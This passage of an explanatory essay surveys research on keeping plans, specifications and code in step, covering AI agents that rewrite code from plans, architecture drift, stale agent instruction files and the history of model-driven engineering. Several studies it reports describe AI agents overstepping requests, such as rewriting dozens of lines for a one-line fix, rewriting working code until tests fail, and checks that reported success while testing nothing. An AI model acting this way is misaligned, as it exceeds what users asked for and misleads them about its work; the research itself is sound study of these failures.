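An AI agent can perform get by summarising code into a plan, and put by rewriting the code from an edited plan. Nobody has to write translation rules, and the agent can try to implement sentences that an ordinary generator would skip, such as the rule about using a code only once. But nothing guarantees that either step obeys the laws. The same plan and program can also lead to different code on different runs, so put is no longer a mathematical function. Even checking PutGet takes judgement, because two summaries can describe the same behaviour in different words.

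*NaturalEdit* (Tang, Meininger and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming tool that works this way. It summarises a piece of code, and when the user asks for a change, it first shows the change as an edit to the summary. Once the user approves, GPT-4.1 rewrites the code using the old code and both versions of the summary. The tool then updates the summary and highlights what changed.

The researchers compared this process with giving the same model the instruction directly, on two standard sets of code-editing tasks. Going through a summary lowered the share of correct programs by about 2% on average, and by 9% in the worst case. Most of the errors arose when the summary left out or simplified something important, such as a boundary condition. This is the same problem as the rounding in the checkout example, and it occurred even though the model could see the old code. Going through a summary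 worked slightly better than direct instruction when the instruction was vague, perhaps because the model had to spell out what it would do.

In a study with 20 developers, participants got 95% of their work right with *NaturalEdit* and 82% with a plainer version. Both versions had summaries, so the comparison doesn't show that a summary is better than none. In the plainer version, participants could change the summary only by rewriting it by hand. They avoided doing so, and made 95 of their 111 code changes by instructing the model directly.

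### Changes that nobody asked for

Under GetPut, an unedited plan should leave the code untouched, and Stevens would like small edits to have small effects. AI models often do more than the request requires. For *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put one or two small bugs into each of 400 short Python programs and asked models to fix them. Because the researchers had planted the bugs, they knew the smallest possible fix, which never touched more than two lines. In one program, changing a single line was enough to pass all five tests, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including checks and conversions that the tests didn't require.

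The researchers measured how much of each program a model changed beyond the smallest fix, where 0 means nothing extra. The average was 0.195, or roughly a fifth of the program. When they asked models to "keep as much of the original code as possible", it fell to 0.131, and the share of working fixes rose by 2.3 percentage points. That instruction is easy to add and seems worth including whenever an agent updates code from a plan, but about two-thirds of the excess remained.

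These were bug fixes, so every program needed some change. A direct test of GetPut would be to give an agent a plan and a program that already agree, ask it to bring the program into line, and count the changes it makes. The owner could run this test on a copy of her own checkout before relying on the agent to carry a real edit.

### Rebuilding code from a description alone

In *AfterVibe*, Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) tested how much of a program a written description can capture. They took 72 code changes that developers at one company had made with an AI assistant. An AI model read each change and the conversation behind it, then wrote a specification. A second agent had to make the same change from the specification. It could see the project as it was before the change, but not the code it was trying to reproduce.

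The researchers scored each rebuilt version out of 6, using tests, a list of required behaviours and an AI model's overall judgement. The average was 5.06, and 54% of the versions they could grade passed all three checks. The average fell to 4.23 when the developers' own summaries replaced the specifications. In one change, a tool for deleting old records had to count failed reads separately from failed deletions. The developer's summary didn't mention this distinction, and the agent working from it counted them together.

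More detailed specifications worked better but took longer to read:

| Average length of specification | Average score out of 6 |
|---|---|
| 2,117 characters | 4.81 |
| 6,960 characters | 5.06 |
| 11,836 characters | 5.55 |

The longest specifications repeated 63% of the distinctive names and values in the code, so some of their advantage came from copying the program rather than describing it. The original changes averaged about 42,000 characters, while the shop owner's five steps total fewer than 500. Her feature is probably smaller than most of these changes, but an agent that rebuilt it from her plan alone would still have to guess a lot.

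Paltenghi and Chandra also ran the rebuilding agent three times on each specification. The average scores were close (5.06, 4.87 and 4.99), and the code was similar from run to run. The code was nearly as similar when both attempts failed, which suggests that agents often fill a gap in the specification in the same wrong way. So if the owner ran her agent twice and got the same rule for combining discounts, she couldn't conclude that her plan had specified that rule.

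### Variation between models and runs

*Measuring What a Specification Determines* (Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych, 2026) separates these cases with a formal definition. A specification determines a decision if every program that follows the specification makes that decision the same way. By this definition, the owner's plan determines the size of the members' discount but not how the discount combines with a code.

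The researchers gave three AI models the same 75 pieces of database code to convert from one system to another, with and without a detailed specification. The specification raised the share of converted code that loaded without errors from 60% to 88%, but it barely changed how often the models agreed on individual decisions, from 83.1% to 83.8%. The models already tended to make many of the same choices, so most of their agreement had little to do with the specification.

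When the experiment was repeated unchanged on 25 of these pieces, the measured effect of the specification on agreement typically varied by 14.4 percentage points between runs. A single successful round trip is therefore weak evidence that the next one will succeed.

Grynets and colleagues also told models to flag any decision the specification left open instead of guessing, but this did not make the models' lists of open questions more accurate. Stevens's fallback of asking the user works only if the agent recognises that it has a choice to make, and this result suggests that telling it to look for such choices may not be enough.

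### Losses that build up

A shop's plan and code may go through many edits, and small errors can accumulate. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) asked models to edit a document and then reverse the edit in a new session. In one task, a model split a set of accounts into separate files by type of expense and then had to merge them. A perfect model would restore the original each time.

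Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 lost an average of 3% to 6% of the content after one edit and its reversal, and about 25% after ten such pairs. Results depended heavily on the kind of document. Of the 19 models tested, 17 kept Python code essentially intact, but the models did worse on ordinary language. When an agent repeatedly updates both a plan and its code, the plan may therefore lose more than the code. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may lose less. Restoring a saved copy avoids the loss if nobody needs the changes made since.

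A round trip between two forms can fail even when no information is lost. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) tested models on lossless text compression, where each compressed version has exactly one correct original. Models often managed each direction separately but failed to get back to where they started. The models were fairly small, and compressing text is very different from updating a plan, but the result shows that skill in each direction doesn't ensure a consistent round trip.

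### Old remedies for AI agents

One-way generation is riskier with an AI model than with an ordinary generator, because the model may round prices differently, or not at all, each time it rewrites the program from a plan that doesn't mention rounding. *Where Did the Variability Go?* (2026) therefore proposes giving the model the existing code and the change to the specification, so that it updates the program instead of starting again. The put function takes the old source for the same reason. The paper also requires the new version to compile and pass its tests. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that providing the old code won't be enough by itself, since their models could see it and still rewrote more than they needed to.

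*The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes a system that treats the code as primary and checks the specification against it, instead of generating code from the specification. Tessl, a commercial tool, tries to carry changes both ways. In Stevens's terms, the paper's system keeps the consistency test but drops *put*. That removes one source of damage, but the owner could no longer change the checkout by editing its description.

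Protected regions may suit AI agents better than they suited code generators. A generator's designer had to decide in advance where people could write, but an agent can work around a protected line almost anywhere. The programmer could mark the rounding line and have software reject any update that altered it. A more flexible safeguard would be a test that places a £19.99 order with a 10% discount code and checks that the price before delivery is £17.99. The agent could then reorganise the code as long as the price stayed right. The plan wouldn't need to mention rounding in either case, so the owner's version could stay short.

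## How plans and models fall out of date

When the shop's code is fixed, the plan stays out of date unless somebody remembers that it exists and updates it. A test can catch changes that break the rounding, but it won't update the owner's five steps. Researchers have studied how programs and their descriptions stop matching since at least the early 1990s, mostly in software architecture, which concerns how a program is divided into parts and which parts may use which others.

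### Drift and erosion

In *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture*, Perry and Wolf (1992) distinguish two ways a program can depart from its design. Erosion happens when people violate the architecture, which they compare to removing a load-bearing wall. Drift happens when people are insensitive to the architecture and make changes that blur it. Drift causes fewer disasters but makes the program harder to adapt. It also makes erosion more likely, because people can't easily respect a design they can no longer see.

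Suppose one part of the shop's program calculates all prices, and only that part may read the discount settings. A programmer erodes the design if she makes the confirmation email code read the settings directly. If she instead writes a second rounding function because she didn't know about the first, she breaks no rule, but the next programmer has to guess which one to use.

Both cases count as drift in the broader sense that a description no longer matches the program. This can happen even when the program improves. If the owner later moves the discount codes into the database to stop customers from reusing them, the old plan will still refer to the settings file.

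*Understanding software architecture erosion* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2021) reviews 73 studies. It defines the intended architecture as the one people want now, not the one they first documented. The documented design, the wanted design and the actual program can therefore all differ. The review also found that erosion affects small systems as well as large ones and can have an "incubation period", so a program that runs well may already have a badly eroded structure.

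### Reflexion models

*Software Reflexion Models* (Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan, 1995) compares an engineer's picture of a program with its code to find where the two disagree. It illustrates the method with a developer who knew how Unix operating systems usually manage memory but had never worked on NetBSD, a version of Unix with about 250,000 lines of code.

1. The developer drew the parts he expected to find and the calls he expected between them. One part was the file system, and another was the "pager", which moves data between memory and disk.
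2. A tool extracted the actual calls from the code. There were more than 15,000, involving 3,000 functions.
3. The developer wrote rules assigning code to the parts in his drawing. Seven lines were enough, because one rule could cover many files, such as every file with "pager" in its name.
4. A second tool compared the drawing with the extracted calls and marked each link between parts as agreeing, unexpected or missing.

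If *E* is the set of expected links and *A* is the set of actual links, agreeing links are in both sets, unexpected links are only in *A*, and missing links are only in *E*.

The developer had expected the pager to call the file system, but the tool found calls only in the opposite direction. By examining them, he learned that the file system used information from the pager to run faster, which he would need to know before changing either part. The comparison took 20 seconds to compute and display, so he could correct his drawing and rerun the comparison several times in an hour.

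An engineer at Microsoft used the same method on Excel, which then had over a million lines of code. The work took four weeks and required almost 1,000 assignment rules. A much smaller program, with 6,000 lines, matched its design documents completely, so code and design documents don't always disagree.

### Whether the document or the code is wrong

An unexpected link shows that the description and the program disagree, but not which one to change. Feilkas, Ratiu and Jürgens investigated this in three business systems at the insurer Munich Re (*The Loss of Architectural Knowledge during System Evolution*, 2009). They converted each system's architecture document into a form that software could check, then asked the developers about every kind of disagreement. If the developers considered the code correct, the researchers changed the description and ran the check again.

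The table counts dependencies, meaning places where one piece of code uses another.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 8,254 | 4,385 | 5,388 |
| Outside the documented architecture | 994 (12%) | 376 (9%) | 1,039 (19%) |
| Share of these due to the document | 90% | 72% | 88% |
| Share of these due to the code | 10% | 28% | 12% |

System C's figure would have been 42% if the researchers had counted one programming technique that routinely bypassed a layer of the design.

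In System A, the document didn't allow the user interface to fetch data directly. The developers deliberately broke this rule because the parts that normally fetched data weren't available during startup, but they never updated the document. Elsewhere, a programmer who didn't know the design bypassed the approved way of using the database, which made the program much slower. An automatic comparison of the code with the document would flag both, though only the second was a mistake.

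The share of document faults may be high partly because developers could excuse existing code by deciding that they had intended it. They also disagreed with each other about the intended design. Still, the result is a reason not to "correct" code automatically whenever it departs from an old plan.

Rosik, Le Gear and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing architectural drift in commercial software development*, used a method based on reflexion models while a small team built a new system. The program departed from its design during the first implementation, and pointing out the differences wasn't enough to get the team to remove them. The method also hid some differences, which can happen when one link in the model stands for many calls in the code, because an improper call may fall under a link that the engineer expected.

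Munich Re had more success after adding the check to its automatic nightly build. Setup took about five days per system. Developers looked at the results each morning, and the descriptions stayed current for as long as the researchers remained in contact, about a year for System A. However, System A had only four architectural changes that year, so its description was fairly easy to keep current.

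### Which documents developers update

Most teams have no such check. *How Software Engineers Use Documentation* (Lethbridge, Singer and Forward, 2003) combined interviews at 13 sites, observation at a telecommunications company and a survey of 48 people. Of the 45 who answered the relevant questions, 68% agreed that documentation is always outdated relative to the software, but 81% agreed that it can be useful anyway. Engineers rarely updated documentation, apart from test documents, when they changed a system, and when they did, it was usually weeks later.

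Engineers kept up short, plainly useful documents, such as test cases, code comments and notes on bugs. They neglected long specifications, whose general ideas often stayed true after the details had changed. The researchers don't attribute this neglect to laziness.

Accuracy also mattered more for documents that were close to the code. The correlation between how accurate a type of document seemed and how often engineers consulted it was 0.58 for low-level designs but only 0.03 for specifications. An agent's plan usually contains both kinds of information. The owner's rule that discounts don't apply to delivery could remain true for years, while the name of the file that calculates the order total could change next week.

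This survey is small and old, but later evidence is similar. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites a study of 395 developers whose architecture documents were mostly incomplete, informal and outdated. *Wait, wasn't that code here before?* (Tan, Wagner and Treude, 2023) reports that more than a quarter of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects had documentation that referred to code no longer there. *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (2022) reports that such references usually lasted for years before anyone fixed them.

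### Comparing a plan with an agent's changes

Anthropic's lesson on plan mode suggests that teams measure how often the change they merge into the project still matches the committed `plan.md`. It doesn't define a match or give any results.

The measure also conflicts with the lesson's advice to keep the plan updated. A team that always updated its plans would score 100% no matter how often its agents departed from them, so the comparison has to use the plan as it was when approved.

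A reflexion model offers a way to make that comparison. The owner's plan supplies the expected changes, and software can extract the actual ones from the project's history. Someone, or an AI model, then has to decide which files belong to which step. The result for the checkout might look like this:

| Change | In the approved plan | In the agent's work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount function in the checkout code | Yes | Yes | Agreeing |
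| Settings file for discount codes | Yes | Yes | Agreeing |
| Box on the checkout page | Yes | Yes | Agreeing |
| Test for misspelt codes | Yes | No | Missing |
| New wording in the confirmation email | No | Yes | Unexpected |
| New column in the database | No | Yes | Unexpected |

Three of the six changes match, but the owner would learn very little from a score of 50%. The new wording in the email may be a sensible addition missing from the plan, whereas the new column breaks a restriction that she approved. She needs to see each disagreement and decide whether to change the code, correct the plan or do nothing.

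She also can't tell from the comparison whether a matching item is correct. The discount function may exist but wrongly apply to delivery. Murphy and colleagues' tools had the same limit, because they compared links without using any information about the code's purpose.

Nobody seems to have published data from many teams on how often merged changes match approved plans. The closest available figure comes from Abdo and Brom's projects, where about 4% of checks found changes to unlisted files. The checks compared only file names, and the coordinating agent ran them itself.

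### Saved plans and standing instructions

Abubakar and colleagues found 85 plan files in public projects, and developers had revised only seven of them. One developer contributed 67 of the files, so the figures largely reflect one person's habits. The researchers consider most of the files short-lived records of a task rather than documents anyone meant to maintain.

These plans averaged 876 words. More than half had sections on files and locations, details that go out of date quickly. But the researchers didn't compare the plans with the code, so a plan that nobody revised may still have matched the finished work.

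The evidence is better for context files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`, which hold standing instructions that agents load at the start of every session. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found that developers had changed 67% of Claude Code context files in more than one commit. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a less encouraging study of 441 company repositories, where 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed after the first commit. How often developers update these files evidently varies between groups of projects.

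Ghimire and Damian checked context files from 3,346 open-source projects against the code. They estimate that 2.2% of the references to files and folders were wrong, compared with 3.5% in the same projects' README files, which are mainly for human readers. Developers fixed 61% of the context-file references that became outdated, usually in the same commit that moved the code. The researchers followed a typical file for only about two months, so they could have missed slower decay.

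Rules about the code's structure were much less accurate. The researchers tested 184 rules of the form "this part must not use that part" and confirmed that the code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written. Nearly all of those stayed broken. The true share is probably higher, because a manual check of 40 rules that seemed to hold found violations of five.

These rules had never been true, so they didn't drift out of date. They describe the structure a team wants rather than the one it has. A plan can contain the same kind of error, for example if it wrongly assumes the checkout calculates the order total in only one place. Updating the plan after each code change won't catch a statement that was false from the beginning.

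### Agents that follow outdated instructions

When an agent finds that a folder is missing, it usually works around the problem without telling anyone, whereas a person may ask a colleague where the folder went. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, gave two AI models 22 small bug-fixing tasks in three real projects, each with one outdated line in its instruction file. They also ran the tasks with that line corrected and with it removed, for 732 runs in total.

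In one project, developers had moved some tests to another folder but left the old test command in the instructions. Agents used the old location in 78 of 80 runs. The command found no tests, but the way the agents shortened its output often made the computer report success. In 19 of 40 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5's first check of its fix tested nothing.

The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run. Sonnet needed about two more tool calls than with the correct command, an increase of a third, and the researchers detected no extra effort in the other two projects. One outdated line therefore adds little work to a single session, but the extra work can recur whenever a task requires that line. No agent corrected the file in any run.

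Conflicts about how to write code caused more damage. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file required one convention, such as a way of reporting errors, and all the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually obeyed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to fit the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those the project no longer passed its original tests.

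Xu and Wu think this happens because agents receive the file as an instruction but see the code only as tool output, which developers train models to treat as less authoritative. That training protects agents from malicious text in files and web pages. When they added a sentence telling the agents to follow the code wherever it disagreed with the documentation, 91.4% of choices matched the code and every run passed its tests.

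In these projects, though, the file was always the outdated side. Suppose instead that a bug makes the checkout discount delivery as well, contrary to the rule in the owner's instruction file. An agent with the extra sentence might treat the bug as correct behaviour and copy it into new code. The sentence suits conventions that merely describe the code, but decisions about what the shop should charge need to take priority over the code. The sentence also asked the agents to point out any conflicts, and both did so in all 160 runs that included it, so the owner could at least settle the matter herself.

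Outdated specifications can also mislead agents. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a project where a specification still named old data fields after developers had replaced them. An agent connected new calculations to the old fields, and the code looked correct until testing revealed the error.

### When to keep a plan current

If the owner discards her plan once the checkout works, it doesn't matter that the plan later becomes inaccurate, and updating it would waste time. The plan still has to be accurate enough during the task for her to supervise the agent, but that depends on whether the agent follows it.

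A plan that she keeps as a record, like the minutes of a meeting, can still accurately show what she approved in June even if the shop works differently by December. It should have a date and a link to the code change it led to, so that nobody mistakes it for a description of the current program.

An outdated plan does the most harm when later agents use it as instructions. Somebody has to maintain such a plan, and software can help. Tan and colleagues built a tool that looks for outdated references whenever a developer submits a change. The project in *Codified Context* uses a program that warns the agent at the start of a session if code has changed without a matching update to its specification. Neither tool can detect whether a rule still reflects what the owner wants.

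She can reduce the work by keeping only the parts that should outlast the task. The delivery rule could go into a test and a short instruction file, while the list of files to change stays with the old plan. She could also store old plans where agents don't routinely look. Otherwise, an agent adding gift cards next year might find the checkout plan, assume it is current and put the new codes in a settings file that the shop no longer uses.

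## Why industry adopted or abandoned model-driven engineering

Some companies generated their products from software models, so they kept the models current for decades. Many others drew diagrams for a while and then stopped. *Is there a future for models in the LLM era?* (Calamo, Mecella and Snoeck, 2026) places the peak of model-driven engineering (MDE) in industry in the early 2010s and describes a gradual loss of popularity before 2020. Most of the main field studies date from around the peak.

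### Fifty professionals and UML

For *UML in Practice* (2013), Petre interviewed 50 professional software developers at 50 companies over two years about whether they used UML, the standard family of software diagrams. She had studied software designers for decades, and academic reviewers had begun to challenge her papers by asking "Where's the UML?" The table shows how the developers said they used it.

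| Use of UML | Developers |
|---|---|
| None | 35 |
| Selective: informal diagrams, kept only while they help | 11 |
| Code generation: diagrams of a settled design, from which tools produce code | 3 |
| Retrofit: diagrams drawn afterwards to satisfy a manager or client | 1 |
| Wholehearted: diagrams throughout development, with the company's backing | 0 |

Most of the 35 non-users knew UML well enough to judge it. Many had tried it on a project or two and found it no better than their existing methods. Some said that it left out the hardware and the wider setting, or that changing one diagram meant checking all the others. Two described disastrous past projects on which clients had asked for UML, then refused to approve the diagrams because they contained too much detail to understand.

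The 11 selective users drew diagrams to think through a problem or discuss it with colleagues. Seven of them used class diagrams, which show the parts of a program and how they relate. They avoided having to keep diagrams consistent by stopping as soon as a diagram was no longer useful. One said a whiteboard and a digital camera covered 95% of his needs.

The three who generated code all worked on product lines (families of similar products) or embedded software, at companies whose main business wasn't software. The developer who retrofitted diagrams did so only when someone required them, and teams that worked this way usually gave the job to a junior member.

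None of the 50 developers used UML wholeheartedly, but two worked for companies that had once tried to, and only pockets of use remained at both. Another developer had helped produce a diagram of an entire system that ran to many pages, came with thousands of words of explanation and took several days to present. He doubted that anyone would maintain it.

Petre found her interviewees through contacts, meetings and mailing lists, so her finding that 70% didn't use UML isn't a reliable estimate for the whole industry. One developer's account also can't represent a large company. Analysts often assumed that software architects used UML more than analysts did, while architects said the same of developers, and developers said the same of architects.

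"Use" is also hard to define in surveys. One of Petre's interviewees had attended a workshop where an IBM speaker asked about 50 people whether they used UML, and about 47 raised their hands. The speaker concluded that they had adopted it fully. The interviewee guessed that 45 of them, like him, occasionally used parts of it.

### Complaints about software models and code

*Perceptions of Software Modeling* (Forward and Lethbridge, 2008) reports a 2007 survey of 113 software practitioners about model-centred and code-centred development. Developers working in a model-centred way change the software model first and the code follows from it, while those working in a code-centred way treat the code as the main description and change it directly. About 90 respondents rated the possible problems of each approach. The table shows the five problems that the largest shares of them rated "bad" or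 "terrible".

| Model-centred work | Share | Code-centred work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software models fall out of step with the code | 68% | The overall design is hard to see | 66% |
| Tools can't easily exchange software models | 52% | The system's behaviour is hard to understand | 61% |
| Tools are too heavyweight | 39% | Code gets worse over time | 55% |
| Tools generate the wrong kind of code | 38% | The system is too hard to restructure | 52% |
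| Software models lack details that the code needs | 36% | Changes are hard to make without adding bugs | 51% |

These developers complained about code as much as about software models, and a good diagram should address their two main complaints about code. In a separate question, 82% thought a model-centred approach made it easier to explain a system to others, compared with 8% who favoured code. More developers favoured code for fixing bugs, by 43% to 29%.

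They mainly wanted software models for communication. When they ranked nine qualities of a software model, 69% put the ability to communicate with others in their top two, while 53% put code generation in their bottom two. Of the 64 who described how they used modelling tools, two-thirds never generated a complete program. So most had to write or finish the code separately and then remember to update the diagram, which probably explains the complaint at the top of the table.

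The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, technology news sites and user groups for UML and other methods. They also asked about "potential difficulties", so some answers may reflect a method's reputation instead of the respondent's experience. The ranking of the complaints is still informative because the same people rated all of them.

### Where MDE paid off

Researchers at Lancaster University looked for people who had used MDE in industry and reported the first results of a year-long study in *Empirical assessment of MDE in industry* (Hutchinson, Whittle and colleagues, 2011). *The State of Practice in Model-Driven Engineering* (Whittle, Hutchinson and Rouncefield, 2014) later summarised a survey of 450 practitioners and interviews with 22 others from 17 companies.

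Reported effects on productivity ranged from a 27% loss to an 800% gain, but most companies seemed to gain between 20% and 30%. The researchers think training and reorganisation can easily cancel out a gain of that size. If a team of ten becomes 25% more productive but has to assign two members to maintain its modelling tools, the other eight produce as much as the ten did before.

Companies that succeeded usually had a better reason for adopting MDE than speed. At a large printer manufacturer, software had been delaying each new generation of printers. After ten years of developing its use of MDE, the company reported that software was no longer the bottleneck. Interviewees also said MDE made it easier to describe a program's architecture explicitly. To write a code generator, developers first had to work out which parts of their programs followed a common pattern.

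Most of the successful companies used *domain-specific languages*, which are small languages designed for one kind of problem. Suppose a company runs online shops for hundreds of clients, each with its own discounts. It could design a language with fixed terms for goods, delivery and single-use codes, and build a generator that turns each client's rules into code. If one person builds both in two working weeks and each shop then takes a day less to set up, the company recovers the time after ten shops. A company that builds only one shop would never recover it. According to Whittle and colleagues, two weeks is realistic for a small language.

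They also found that companies rarely generated whole systems, and that savings in one department could create costs in another. One organisation had to certify its code for use in government information systems. The generated code was inefficient and hard to read, so certification cost eight times as much as before.

The article calls MDE "widespread", but its survey can't show that. The researchers recruited people with MDE experience through software engineering mailing lists and the website of the Object Management Group, which controls UML. People who had abandoned MDE had less reason to answer, and most interviewees were positive about it, so the study is better evidence of how MDE succeeds than of how often it succeeds.

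### Control software for cars

Many car manufacturers generate control software from software models, according to Selim, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Model Transformations for Migrating Legacy Models*. Kuhn, Murphy and Thompson (2012), in *An Exploratory Study of Forces and Frictions affecting Large-Scale Model-Driven Development*, interviewed 12 engineers and eight managers at General Motors, where tools generated all of the code in the process they studied. The work passed through several hands:

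1. An expert in vehicles, usually a mechanical or electrical engineer, decided how a feature such as a clutch control should behave.
2. A software modeller described that behaviour in Simulink, whose diagrams resemble electrical circuits, or in Rhapsody, which uses parts of UML.
3. A generator turned the description into code, following rules that a separate specialist team maintained.
4. Engineers tested the code and installed it on the car's chips. Every six weeks, other teams received a new release and adjusted it for particular cars.

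This arrangement suited the product because the company could reuse the description of a feature across many car models, years and national markets. Engineers could also test a design on a simulated vehicle before the real one was available.

The engineers still found the diagrams hard to work with. A typical Simulink diagram had about 100,000 blocks in a dozen nested layers. All 12 engineers had trouble seeing what had changed between two versions. Vehicle experts marked changes in red on screenshots and sent them to the modellers in PowerPoint files, while test engineers compared the generated code instead of the diagrams. One team covered a wall with a printout of an entire diagram so they wouldn't miss a block.

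Generating code could also slow engineers down. A build sometimes took several hours, compared with about half an hour using older C programming tools. If engineers needed to change the software during a test drive, they had to finish the drive another day.

Volvo Cars was newer to this way of working. For *Industrial Adoption of Model-Driven Engineering* (2013), Whittle, Hutchinson and colleagues interviewed ten people in a unit there that had recently begun developing its own software for electric propulsion. Volvo had put considerable effort into turning Simulink from a tool for specifications and prototypes into one that generated code. The vehicle experts trusted Simulink, and one explained that it suited their software because the software took in a few signals, made a few decisions and produced an output, without complex algorithms.

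### Telecommunications at Motorola and Ericsson

Motorola adopted model-driven engineering early to reduce development costs as its systems grew more complex. In *Model-Driven Engineering in a Large Industrial Context* (2005), Baker, Loh and Weil describe how the company relied on rigorous software models throughout development. Weigert, Weil and colleagues later reported in *Experiences in Deploying Model-driven Engineering* that this approach "dramatically increased" the quality and reliability of Motorola's telecommunications software and the productivity of its engineers. They credited a suitable modelling language, a powerful generator designed for telecommunications and a team that helped others adopt the method.

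These are engineers' accounts of their own company's work. They show that MDE could succeed in a large organisation, but a company that abandons a method has less reason to publish a paper about it. Kuhn and colleagues cite a review of 25 papers on MDE, nearly all of them reports from single projects with mostly anecdotal results. Such reports also can't separate the effect of MDE from the effect of a capable team with strong support.

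Ericsson's radio base station unit had used MDE since the late 1980s. Base stations exchange many messages, sometimes waiting for a reply and sometimes continuing without one, and the modelling tool handled this automatically. One engineer told Whittle and colleagues that after he moved to a project that used C++, the team spent a lot of time on problems the tool had previously handled, and that these problems constantly caused errors.

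The tool was less helpful for other problems. An Ericsson interviewee warned that a team that tried to model cleverly could end up worse off than if it had written C++.

### What the successes had in common

In most of these cases, companies used MDE for a narrow type of software, described it precisely and generated working code from the description. These practices support one another. A narrow domain has a limited number of concepts, so a language can define each one exactly, and a generator can then apply the same rules every time. If many products use the generator, it is worth having a specialist team maintain it and fix its faults. Programmers who trust the generator have little reason to edit its output, so the software model still describes the program accurately.

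Programmers who don't trust generated code are likely to check or rewrite it, which eliminates the benefits. In a 2002 survey that Petre cites, none of the 226 developers considered such code ready for production, but the engineers at Volvo and General Motors depended on it every day.

Even a language built for a narrow domain may not work for more than one company. An interviewee in the 2013 study described a domain-specific language for pension rules that a second company couldn't use because its own rules were completely different.

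*Comparing and contrasting model-driven engineering at three large companies* (Burden, Heldal and Whittle, 2014) reports the Lancaster group's finding that companies that succeeded with model-driven engineering developed domain-specific languages, had a clear business case and were committed at every level. In a lecture on the same research (*CS 846*, 2012), Atlee adds that these companies' software was often one component of a larger product. The software in the cars and base stations was also part of a larger product, and engineers already knew what it had to do and could describe it in established terms.

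### Poor tools

Developers often blamed the tools. One interviewee counted 250 menu items in a single IBM product. Another described a company that spent heavily on building its own tool, then abandoned it after a version change elsewhere in its software made its software models unusable. Respondents to a survey by Whittle and colleagues together reported regularly using more than 100 tools and over 40 modelling languages, so newcomers had no obvious standard to learn.

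But poor tools didn't stop everyone. Most of the 19 people in the first group of interviews that Whittle and colleagues analysed in 2013 had been very successful with MDE. All those who succeeded had built their own tools, heavily adapted commercial ones or spent a lot of time working around them. Whittle and colleagues answer "yes and no" to the question in their subtitle, whether the tools are really the problem.

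That answer may understate the problem, because the interviews mostly reached companies that had overcome it. A company without the skills to build its own tools might have given up for this reason. Better tools would probably have helped more companies succeed, but they wouldn't have helped where nobody needed a diagram.

### Training and organisation

MDE also changed who controlled the software. Architects tended to like MDE because they could build their design rules into the generator and have every team follow them. Expert programmers and people who enjoyed trying new programming techniques often resisted because they expected to lose influence or creative freedom. A parallel study at General Motors, which Kuhn and colleagues summarise, found that the change disrupted the organisation and caused problems with morale and power.

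Companies disagreed about how much training people needed. One had to retrain hundreds of programmers, many of whom never became comfortable with abstract descriptions. Others thought only a tiny share of programmers had this difficulty. Some managers took a simple diagram as a sign of too little thought, so their architects made diagrams more complicated than necessary.

Atlee lists the organisational factors that the Lancaster group associated with success and failure. Successful companies had a real need for a new method, introduced it gradually and changed it as they learned. Unsuccessful ones tended to adopt it all at once because of its advertised benefits, with support from either managers or developers but not both. *Model-Driven Engineering Practices in Industry* (Hutchinson, Rouncefield and Whittle, 2011) also emphasises organisational factors over purely technical ones, based on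 case studies of three companies.

This evidence has two weaknesses as an explanation. People described their projects in hindsight, and a project that is going well tends to win commitment, so the commitment may have been partly a result of success. Whittle and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the same factors affect the adoption of any new technology. These factors help explain why one company did better with MDE than another, but not why so many developers who liked diagrams stopped maintaining them.

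### The wrong level of abstraction

A software model saves effort only if it leaves out details that someone would otherwise have to write. Many of the Simulink diagrams at General Motors kept those details, with a separate block for each addition, division and condition. Engineers also struggled to do things that ordinary programming languages make easy, such as moving repeated logic into a reusable function. Kuhn and colleagues concluded that the diagrams seemed less abstract than modern source code.

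UML diagrams often left out details that programmers needed. Petre's interviewees wanted a notation loose enough for exploring ideas, but a code generator needs an exact one. A diagram detailed enough for the generator could be too complicated to show a client.

A narrow domain makes this conflict easier to resolve, since the generator can supply details that are the same in every product. In the online shop example, the generator could round every price to a whole penny, so nobody would have to mention rounding in a client's discount rules. People would write only the details that differ between clients.

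A narrow domain may matter more than a special language for it. The three people in Petre's study who generated code all used UML, the general-purpose notation that most of the others had rejected, but they used it for product lines or embedded software. Three people are too few to settle the question, though their experience fits the larger interview studies.

Calamo and colleagues think MDE declined for a related reason, which is that turning a client's requirements into a good software model is very hard and fewer and fewer professionals can do it. In Forward and Lethbridge's survey, only 10% rated the difficulty of understanding modelling languages as a bad or terrible problem. Both can be true, because someone who reads a notation easily may still not know what to write in it.

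### Maintaining two descriptions

The remaining explanation is that developers had to maintain both the diagrams and the code, which was the most common serious complaint in Forward and Lethbridge's survey. ACM Queue similarly reports that developers valued software models as documentation and rough sketches, but that ambiguity and mismatches with the finished code later made them less useful.

Generating the code removes this work only if people don't edit the output. At one company in the 2013 interviews, developers couldn't control the templates that a commercial tool used, so they edited the generated code by hand. The company then needed a procedure to manage those edits. InfoQ's *8 reasons why MDE fails* also identifies manual edits to generated code as a cause of round-trip problems.

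General Motors generated all of its code from diagrams, which kept the two consistent, but its engineers still had to keep the diagrams consistent with the requirements documents. These documents described the same features in a mix of ordinary language, figures and informal code. None of the 12 engineers had a direct way to get from a paragraph in a document to the matching block in a diagram, so they wrote each change request's number in both places and searched for it later. If someone forgot the number or misspelt a name, the connection was lost.

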